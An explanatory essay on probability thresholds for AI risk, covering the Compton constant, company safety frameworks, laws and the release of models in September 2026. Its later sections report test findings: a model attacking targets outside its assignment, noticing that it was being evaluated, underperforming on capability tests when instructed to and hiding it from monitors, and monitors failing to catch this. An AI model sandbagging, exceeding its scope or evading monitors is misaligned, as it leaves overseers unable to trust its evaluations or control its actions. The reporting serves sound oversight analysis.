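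People can also compare a risk with the level they would tolerate, even if they don't agree on a number for either. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in September 2026, reported a survey of American national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to pursue global leadership in AI.

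## Numerical thresholds proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed limiting the risk of human extinction from AI to between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. Most other proposals either call for an estimate of the risk without setting a maximum, or describe a limit without giving a number.

### The Compton constant

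In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, called on AI companies to calculate the danger before releasing an all-powerful system, as he believed Compton had done before the Trinity test. He said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) that it was "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He thought that if several companies agreed on the result, this would create the "political will" for global safety rules.

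He wants them to calculate the Compton constant. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark wrote with three of his students, defines it as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. This is narrower than most people's p(doom) in that it leaves out disasters that people cause with AI they do control, and it assumes that somebody builds the superintelligence. But it also includes cases where an AI escapes without killing anyone. The paper lists Amodei's 10 to 20 per cent among its estimates of the constant, although he was guessing at the chance that things would go wrong in any way.

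Tegmark told The Guardian that he had calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The newspaper did not report his assumptions, but the figure probably comes from "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight", which mathematically models weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. It estimates how often supervision fails when the strongest AI is ahead of the first supervisor by a margin that would let a chess player win ten games out of eleven. The estimated failure rates for its four tasks range from 48 to 91 per cent, and two are about 90 per cent.

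If so, the 90 per cent is conditional on someone building an AI that far ahead of its supervisors, people relying on this kind of supervision to control it, and the test tasks resembling the real situation. Engels and colleagues describe their tasks as relatively simple, leave a realistic estimate of the constant to future work, and leave open whether such supervision will succeed in the real world.

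Tegmark did not say how high a Compton constant would be too high. The paper cites the numerical limits that American regulators set for aircraft and nuclear reactors as a motivation, but it doesn't propose one for AI. A company could therefore do what he asked, publish a figure of 90 per cent, and continue developing its AI. Presumably he expects that if several companies published figures that high, governments would stop them.

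The name is a little unfortunate, because Tegmark took it from the estimate in Buck's article, which Bethe and others discredited, and not from the threshold. Two accounts of Tegmark's proposal also differ by a factor of 90 on the size of that estimate. Engels and colleagues give it as 3 × 10^-5, ten times Buck's figure, and The Guardian gives it as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure.

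The paper also considers what happens if the risk repeats. Suppose that developers put each new generation of AI under the supervision of the last at regular intervals, τ, and that every handover carries the same probability p of permanently losing control. The chance that people are still in control after a time t is

(1 − p)^(t/τ)

This is the earlier formula for getting through repeated risks safely, with t/τ as the number of attempts. The control half-life is the time it takes for that chance to fall to one half:

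half-life = τ × ln(1/2) ÷ ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. (The paper prints both formulas with small slips, and these are the correct forms.) With one handover a year, a Compton constant of 10 per cent gives a half-life of about six and a half years. A constant of 1 per cent gives 69 years, and three in a million gives about 230,000 years.

Doubling the interval between handovers doubles the half-life. A limit on the constant alone would therefore not control the total risk, because a company could respect the limit and still take the risk every month. As with the forager's mushrooms, the formula overstates the later danger if every handover depends on the same unknown fact about whether supervision works.

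### Russell's yearly limit

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell reasons that if one in ten million a year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Shortform (2025), summarising his December 2025 interview on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, gives his limit as less than one in 100 million a year.

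Working backwards from his multiples gives the risk he thinks AI poses now:

10^-8 × 100,000 = 10^-9 × 1,000,000 = 10^-3

or 0.1 per cent a year. Hubinger's estimate implies at least ten times as much, which would make AI a million to ten million times too dangerous.

Engels and colleagues cite an American limit of 10^-4 a year for damage to a reactor's core, which is a thousand times looser than Russell's starting figure for a meltdown. He may have been thinking of newer reactor designs, or of accidents that spread radiation outside the plant. Starting from 10^-4 and following the same steps would give a limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year, a range that includes three in a million.

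The step from a meltdown to extinction is harder to defend. Russell treats extinction as only ten to a hundred times less acceptable than a meltdown, but even a terrible reactor accident would leave nearly everyone alive. Suppose a meltdown kills 1,000 people. Kent's proportional rule, applied to today's population of about eight billion, then gives

(10^-7 × 1,000) ÷ (8 × 10^9) ≈ 10^-14 per year

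Russell's limit is roughly 80,000 to 800,000 times looser than this and permits 8 to 80 expected deaths a year. It is more lenient than the standards that regulators apply to dams and chemical plants.

Another possible justification for his range is that it matches the asteroid test. It would allow AI to add about as much extinction risk as asteroids were thought to pose when physicists discussed that test for particle colliders, though Kent's objection to the test applies here too.

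Russell told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". That would produce a scale like the FAA's for aircraft failures, with the strictest limit for extinction. He also said that the chief executive of one AI company had told him privately that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because governments would then regulate. Regulating after a disaster would reverse the order Kent wanted, in which people agree on limits before anyone runs the experiment.

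### Refusing one per cent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses a story about a taxi to argue that a risk is too high without saying what would be low enough. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, says that any sane person would decline.

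He is right about the taxi, but the story is persuasive largely because the jump saves only five minutes. If each passenger has forty years left to live, or about 21 million minutes, and only time counts, saving five minutes justifies a risk of death of at most one in four million, about a twelfth of Compton's threshold. To justify a 1 per cent risk, the jump would have to save each passenger about five months. The story therefore shows that 1 per cent is far too much for a trivial benefit, but not whether it is too much for a very large one, such as the cures Amodei hopes for.

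The taxi driver also does something that AI companies haven't done, which is to ask his passengers.

### A threshold with the numbers left blank

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI worked out what a risk threshold for AI would have to specify, but did not choose a number. In their example, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to do X amount of economic damage must not increase by more than Y percentage points.

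Suppose that X is a billion dollars, Y is 0.1, and the chance of such an attack over the next year is 2 per cent without the new model. The company could release the model only if the chance with it was 2.1 per cent or less. The rule uses percentage points because relative increases are misleading. In the paper's example, a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

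Anyone choosing Y must first decide which harms to count together. American regulators used to have three separate limits for a rocket launch, covering debris, toxic gas and blast, and each allowed a risk of 30 in a million. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total almost unchanged. But if an AI company splits its one limit for biological attacks into five limits for five kinds of attack, each as high as the original, it allows five times as much total risk.

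The period also matters. Twelve months would suit a company's business cycle, but terrorists may need several years to develop a biological weapon, so a one-year limit could miss the harm. The threshold also has to cover the whole world, since a cyberattack can hit a computer anywhere, and it has to specify which causes of harm count. The authors suggest that it might include harm that criminals do with a model but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to one.

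The hardest of these choices is the baseline. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the marginal risk. They don't recommend this for new dangers, such as an AI acting against its makers, because there is no existing risk to subtract. Even for cyberattacks, it isn't clear whether the baseline should be a world without AI, today's AI, or the models that competitors are about to release. If each company includes its rivals' future models in the baseline, its own model will appear to add almost no risk, and all of them can behave recklessly because they expect the others to.

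The paper found three ways in which regulators choose the level of a risk threshold. Some look at the risks people already take, such as driving. Most copy other regulators. A few weigh costs against benefits. The shipping industry, for example, used aviation to estimate how much economic benefit society expects for each life put at risk.

Copying thresholds from other industries works tolerably well for the risk to one person, where many regulators have settled on one in a million a year, but badly for large accidents. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people is one in a million under one British rule and one in 100 billion under a Swiss one, a factor of 100,000. Setting thresholds for AI may therefore require weighing costs and benefits, though the method used in shipping measures benefit by company revenue, and a scientific discovery can be worth far more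 to the public than to the company that made it.

### Estimates that inform a decision

Koessler and colleagues would not let even a fully specified risk threshold decide by itself whether a company may release a model, mainly because nobody can estimate the risk reliably. There have been few accidents, the worst outcomes are rare, and researchers understand poorly how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weaknesses in a country's defences.

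Suppose the limit is an increase of 0.1 percentage points and a company's best estimate is 0.05, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The true increase could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.5 points, so it could be well below the limit or as high as five times the limit. Under a strict rule, whether the company complied would depend on which experts it consulted.

Capability thresholds are easier to check, because evaluators can test whether a model gives working instructions for making a toxin. But how dangerous that ability is depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access, and how well prepared society is. Some regulators instead use the amount of computation in the training run, which is easier still to measure but a less direct indicator of risk. The paper treats it as useful only for picking out which models need a closer look.

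Their solution is to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. The company or regulator first chooses a limit on the risk of harm. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from an ability in the AI to the harm. For a biological attack, the steps might be that terrorists think of a weapon, develop it, and use it. Finally, it works out how capable the AI could become before the risk passed the limit.

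For example, suppose that ten groups a year would attempt such an attack, and that an AI with a certain level of skill would raise each group's chance of success from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000. The yearly chance of a successful attack would rise by

10 × 0.002 = 0.02

or about 2 percentage points. If the limit were 1 point, a model with that level of skill would need safeguards that kept at least half of the groups from using it. The company could then test its models for that skill, without estimating the number of terrorists again before every release. The estimate doesn't disappear in this procedure. It moves to an earlier stage, when there is more time to argue about it and no finished product waiting.

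The paper also argues that a risk threshold can directly inform a decision as long as it doesn't settle it. Crossing the threshold might require a company to tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release, or might trigger extra tests by outsiders. The paper would even let a company keep a capability threshold unchanged after an estimate shows the risk to be too high, if the benefits are substantial or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate.

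This flexibility is the proposal's weak point. Fixing a limit beforehand was supposed to stop companies from excusing whatever risk they found, but a company that may set the estimate aside whenever it seems unreliable can still excuse the risk in much the same way, particularly since the paper describes all such estimates as unreliable at present. A rigid rule, though, would strengthen the temptation to understate the risk. One remedy the paper proposes for that is to ask separate experts about separate steps, such as acquiring the ingredients for a weapon and releasing it, so that each expert judges only part of the risk.

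The paper leaves the choice of numbers mainly to regulators, whom it describes as the most legitimate people to make it, but encourages companies to start experimenting. Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) listed unresolved problems at each stage of risk management, including deciding how much risk is acceptable. It deliberately proposed no solutions.

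### A condition without a number

In October 2025 about 800 people, including Russell, signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* notes that Altman and Amodei did not sign, although both had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

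The letter sets a go/no-go criterion without a probability, so it avoids the main difficulty with risk thresholds, which is estimating the risk. Requiring public support also addresses the complaint that companies impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. The surveys of AI researchers showed that scientists are far from the required consensus.

The condition still depends on an unstated number, because a scientist who declares superintelligence safe must have some idea of how much risk that allows. Two scientists could both put the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent, and one might call that safe and the other unacceptable. Counting their votes would suggest that they disagreed about AI, when they disagreed about how much risk to accept. The words "broad" and "strong" are also open to interpretation, so a government that wanted to lift the ban early could probably find a reading that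 allowed it.

The letter is clearer about who has to prove what. Under a ban with conditions, those who want to build superintelligence must show that it is safe, while without a ban their opponents must show that it is dangerous. With a limit as strict as Russell's, this could matter more than the limit itself, because nobody can currently show whether the yearly risk of extinction from AI is above or below one in 100 million, so whichever side has to provide the proof will lose.

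Koessler and colleagues would also put much of this burden on companies. They suggest that regulators could require a company to justify its risk estimates in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They add that regulators may still have to make their own estimates.

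## What company frameworks and laws use as thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies each promised to publish the threshold at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model if they could not keep the risks below it. Each company could choose its own threshold and define it by a model's abilities, by an estimate of risk, or in other ways.

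*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* counts twelve companies that published safety policies after the summit. Most of them define their thresholds by what a model can do. Google DeepMind, for example, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

### Anthropic's change of policy

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), an update of a 2023 document, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risks "below acceptable levels". It did not say what probability was acceptable, but listed levels of ability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause if its models were about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready.

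Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that commitment. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, argues that if one careful company pauses while the others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone.

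The recommendations apply at four capability thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few hundred experts able to design new weapons that could do as much damage as Covid-19. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage their makers' work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than five times the cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

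Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. For new biological weapons, the argument should be that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This limits marginal risk but gives no number. If a model doubled a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills ten million people, the increase would be only a tenth of a percentage point, which one reader could call insignificant. It would also add 10,000 expected deaths a year, more than the 7,000 or so at Compton's threshold.

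Anthropic still commits to stopping in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

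Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is what people usually fear in an AI race. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations too, and it revised the policy in April 2026 to make clear that it remained free to pause, though any company can do so without a policy.

The new policy also requires Risk Reports every three to six months, in which Anthropic must assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Decision-makers ought to make this comparison, and few companies have promised to publish it. Anthropic says in its summary of the changes that the reports "quantify risk", but the policy does not require a probability.

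### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each kind of ability has two levels, High and Critical. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

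The 2025 text does require OpenAI to halt further development when a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate for that level. The halt therefore ends once OpenAI decides which safeguards are good enough, regardless of how much risk remains after it applies them.

For release, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 text clearly better than its predecessor but complained that the parts on safeguards rarely specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work. The same complaint applies to Anthropic's "strong argument" standard.

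In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. Much of the text dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later the company classed its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Fixing a limit early is less useful if the company revises it when its models get close to it. The revision may still make the rules stricter. OpenAI described it as part of a general tightening, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead.

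OpenAI has also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy regulators. In it, severe harm starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, far below the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophe differently. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

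The regulatory document comes closer to a risk threshold than either company's main policy. OpenAI writes there that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless added safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI thus describes the estimate and the limit that Koessler and colleagues asked for, but gives no number for either.

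### Why companies limit capabilities

Companies prefer capability thresholds mainly because abilities are easier to test than risks are to estimate, as Koessler and colleagues noted. Before OpenAI deploys a model, it runs tests that are easy enough to repeat often. It decides beforehand which scores suggest that the model may have reached a new tier. A low score can help rule that out, but a high score doesn't prove it, so OpenAI then looks at other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to make the model do harm and evaluations by outside organisations. It treats the result of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because people may later find ways to get more out of it. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

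The test score is therefore a proxy for an ability, which is a proxy for a risk. Each substitution makes the rule easier to apply but less informative about the danger. A model might pass every test because the tests were too easy, or fail one even though nobody who wants to do harm can get access to it.

The highest thresholds are also becoming hard to test. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic has since revised that threshold twice. Under the July version, a model would not cross it if the overall pace of progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should identify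 the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace does not qualify. But a laboratory could then come to depend on AI for most of its progress without crossing the threshold.

Safety margins have also been hard to quantify. An early version of Anthropic's policy required a buffer large enough that a model would stay below a capability threshold even if the computation behind it increased sixfold. In 2024 Anthropic replaced this requirement with informal estimates, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. That is probably true, and it is also a reason to doubt how much anyone can infer when a model is below a threshold.

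Capability thresholds also leave out how much risk remains once safeguards are in place. Two companies could adopt the same thresholds and safeguards and both comply, even if one believed the remaining risk was one in a million and the other believed it was one in twenty. When Amodei gave his 25 per cent estimate in September 2025, Anthropic still promised in its policy to keep risks below acceptable levels. The two statements did not strictly conflict, since his figure covered the whole industry and the policy covered only Anthropic's models, but readers could not tell from the policy how much of the 25 per cent Anthropic thought it was responsible for.

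In November 2026 Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that companies adopt capability thresholds together. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests measuring them partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it is even less directly related to any particular harm than a test of hacking skill. The proposal does not include a number.

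### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Frameworks increasingly allow a company to take its competitors into account. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems pose relatively less risk given the risks that other companies' systems unavoidably pose. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall level of risk does not increase. Meta's 2025 framework included the comparison in the threshold itself, reserving the most serious category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that only matched one already available would therefore not qualify.

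There is a sound argument for this, since withholding a model protects nobody if a criminal can get the same help from another company's. But every company can use that argument at once. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and the availability of at least one of them raises the yearly chance of a biological attack by 1 percentage point. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk because the other is available. If both withdrew their models, the risk would fall by 1 percentage point.

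A limit also becomes looser if its baseline moves after each release. If each new model may add up to 0.1 percentage points to the risk that existed just before its release, ten releases in a year could add a full point even though every company complied. If the baseline stayed fixed at the start of the year, the limit would apply to all ten releases together.

The argument about competitors is much weaker for loss of control. A criminal needs only one model, so a second adds little risk, but an AI that escapes its developer's control is dangerous whether or not another company's AI might also escape. If two companies each run an independent 1 per cent risk of such an escape, the chance of at least one is 1.99 per cent.

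Some thresholds have a fixed baseline. OpenAI judges whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. But OpenAI's lowest tier for cyberattacks covers assistance equivalent to "publicly available resources", which now include AI models that would have seemed alarming a few years ago.

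Anthropic sets some procedural requirements for using the marginal argument. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report must be approved by the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The report must explain how competitors' models affected the assessment and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. These rules should make it easier to notice when the company is relying on its competitors' behaviour, but they don't limit how far the total risk can rise.

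### Deaths and dollars in the law

GovAI describes company frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. That may be why the laws, like the frameworks, don't use probabilities as thresholds.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage such risks. Laws in New York and Illinois also define catastrophe by deaths or dollar damage. None of these laws sets a probability of catastrophe at which a company must stop.

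California's definition sets no maximum frequency, unlike HSE's limit for industrial accidents, which also starts at 50 deaths. "Foreseeable and material" presumably excludes far-fetched risks, but a lawyer could argue that it covers a one-in-a-hundred risk and not a one-in-a-million risk, or that it covers both. The definition also has no higher category, so an accident that kills 51 people is classed with one that kills everyone. American dam regulators, by contrast, tightened their limit as the number of deaths increased, up to a thousand.

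The European rules are more demanding about procedure. A company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework with criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The criteria are tiers based on what a model can do, and the company may add estimates of risk. The company must then justify its decision on whether to proceed. But it writes the criteria itself, and the Code doesn't set a maximum probability. To help companies follow these rules, the research non-profit METR (2025) wrote a sample framework with a section on risk acceptance, but added a disclaimer that it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels.

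California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. If a company promised to keep the yearly risk of a catastrophe below one in 10,000, its internal estimates could become evidence against it. If it promised only to keep the risk "acceptable", a prosecutor would first have to show what that meant. A legal duty to state a number would remove the advantage of vagueness, but companies would still be tempted to choose a high one.

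### Independent assessments

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, did the most detailed review of the frameworks. Its researchers scored the twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded a quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The scores cover the 2025 frameworks, so they do not reflect Anthropic's later rewrite.

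Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The limits often depended on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" rather than measurable conditions. The researchers also found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and that some had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation. With explicit numbers, a change such as loosening a limit from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 would be easier to spot.

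SaferAI's researchers graded documents, which may be better or worse than what the companies actually do, so a low score doesn't prove recklessness. They mostly checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. They also chose the standard, basing it on a risk management framework that some of them had helped write. A researcher who thought numerical risk estimates for AI were worthless would have given that criterion less weight.

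In their 2026 literature review, Ziosi and colleagues suggest why these gaps might persist. In established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it identifies or analyses any particular risk. One such criterion is that no single failure shall cause loss of life. They warn that some emerging AI practices don't fit this process and may undermine it. They also distinguish problems that companies could fix by following existing standards from those on which scientists have not yet agreed.

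SaferAI's results suggest that both kinds of problem are present. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median. Its highest category score would be 75 per cent for governance, where other industries offer plenty of examples, and its lowest would be 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting a limit on acceptable risk.

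## Three release decisions of September 2026

Under these frameworks, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. By 28 September OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra. These decisions are the best available evidence of what the companies mean when they promise to keep risks "acceptable" or to "sufficiently minimize" them.

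### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to decide whether Astra's hacking ability had reached the Critical level and, if so, whether its safeguards were good enough. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It slowed Astra's development, as its framework required, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were now sufficient. The release began two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

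The evidence that Astra was Critical is fairly strong. Astra got full marks on a public test that uses 41 known flaws in browser software, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model may have seen some of them in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's security experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system in a laboratory, without giving it any ideas, and it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in both.

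The security company Irregular, which also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the definition of Critical refers to hardened targets, OpenAI could have cited this result to argue for a lower level, but it chose the classification that put more restrictions on its product.

One of those restrictions is on access. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI gave the strongest hacking functions only to a small group of testers. In one test, the standard version completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write demonstration attack code, compared with 92 per cent for the version for vetted security professionals.

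OpenAI also tested Astra with prompts designed to trick a model into helping hackers. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. This is a large improvement, but it isn't an estimate of risk. If an attacker had ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59 per cent

The real chance should be much lower, because this test left out the other safeguards, such as programs that scan conversations and bans on suspicious accounts. Four outside firms attacked the whole system and found no trick that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI doesn't estimate the remaining chance.

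### What the alignment tests measured

Astra could also do harm that no user asked for. To estimate how often it would misbehave, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work with AI coding tools and had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation. A monitoring program rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 is an action that seems to be part of a broader plan against the user's wishes.

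Astra received 34 flags at level 3, against 73 for Sol, and neither model received any at level 4. These are real frequencies, unlike the personal estimates that company leaders give in interviews. But a count of zero leaves room for a small risk. By the earlier formula for repeated risks, the chance of seeing no level 4 action in n tasks would be above 5 per cent as long as the probability on each task was below roughly

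3 ÷ n = 3 ÷ 54,218 ≈ 1 in 18,000

At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 55 such actions. The monitor may also have missed some. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would also require estimating how often a level 4 action leads to one.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute cautioned that Astra often suspected the exercise was a simulation, so it might behave differently in reality.

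Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these findings. Six days after the release, it also revised the card to clarify that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

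Astra was harder to supervise than Sol. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI's monitors read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI also instructed Astra to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities and to hide that it was doing so. The monitors mostly missed it, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this without being told to. Capability thresholds depend on such tests, so a model that hid its abilities could be rated below a threshold it had crossed. OpenAI released Astra anyway, because other tests suggested that it was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions.

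The company says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it does not say what the limit is.

### Who decided, and on what number

OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided. The public card summarizes the internal report but omits details that could help attackers. Outsiders tested the model, but OpenAI does not say that any of them had a vote or a veto. Kent wanted disinterested experts to debate whether a risk was acceptable, but here outsiders supplied only some of the evidence.

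OpenAI set some numbers beforehand, but they are pass marks for tests. In a new biology test, for example, Astra had to predict how mutations affect a human protein. A score of 0.60 would have suggested that Astra was nearing the Critical level for biological weapons, and it scored 0.40. OpenAI chose the mark after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits the choice was difficult.

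OpenAI's account of Astra gives no probability of severe harm, but it includes some of the information needed to estimate one. It lists three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. For each, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the skill, time or money an attacker needs. The method that Koessler and colleagues proposed would also require estimates of how many attackers would try and how many more would succeed. Without those estimates, readers can't tell how much risk OpenAI's leaders accepted, even if they believe every test result.

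### Claude Opus 5.5 and the meaning of "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its makers' intentions, as "low" for Opus 5.5, after more than a year of rating it "very low". The earlier ratings come from Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, its later report on sabotage, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, and *Claude Opus 4.8* and *Claude Opus 5*, two articles by Zvi that quote the company.

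| Model | Date of rating | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | "Very low, but not completely negligible" |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Very low, but higher than before Claude Mythos Preview |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Very low, but higher than before Claude Mythos Preview |
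| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | "Low" |

None of these ratings has a number attached, whereas HSE's "broadly acceptable" means a risk of death below one in a million a year. One reader might take "very low" to mean one in 1,000, while another might take it to mean one in 100,000. If the harm were the death of all eight billion people alive, the first reading would imply 8 million expected deaths and the second 80,000.

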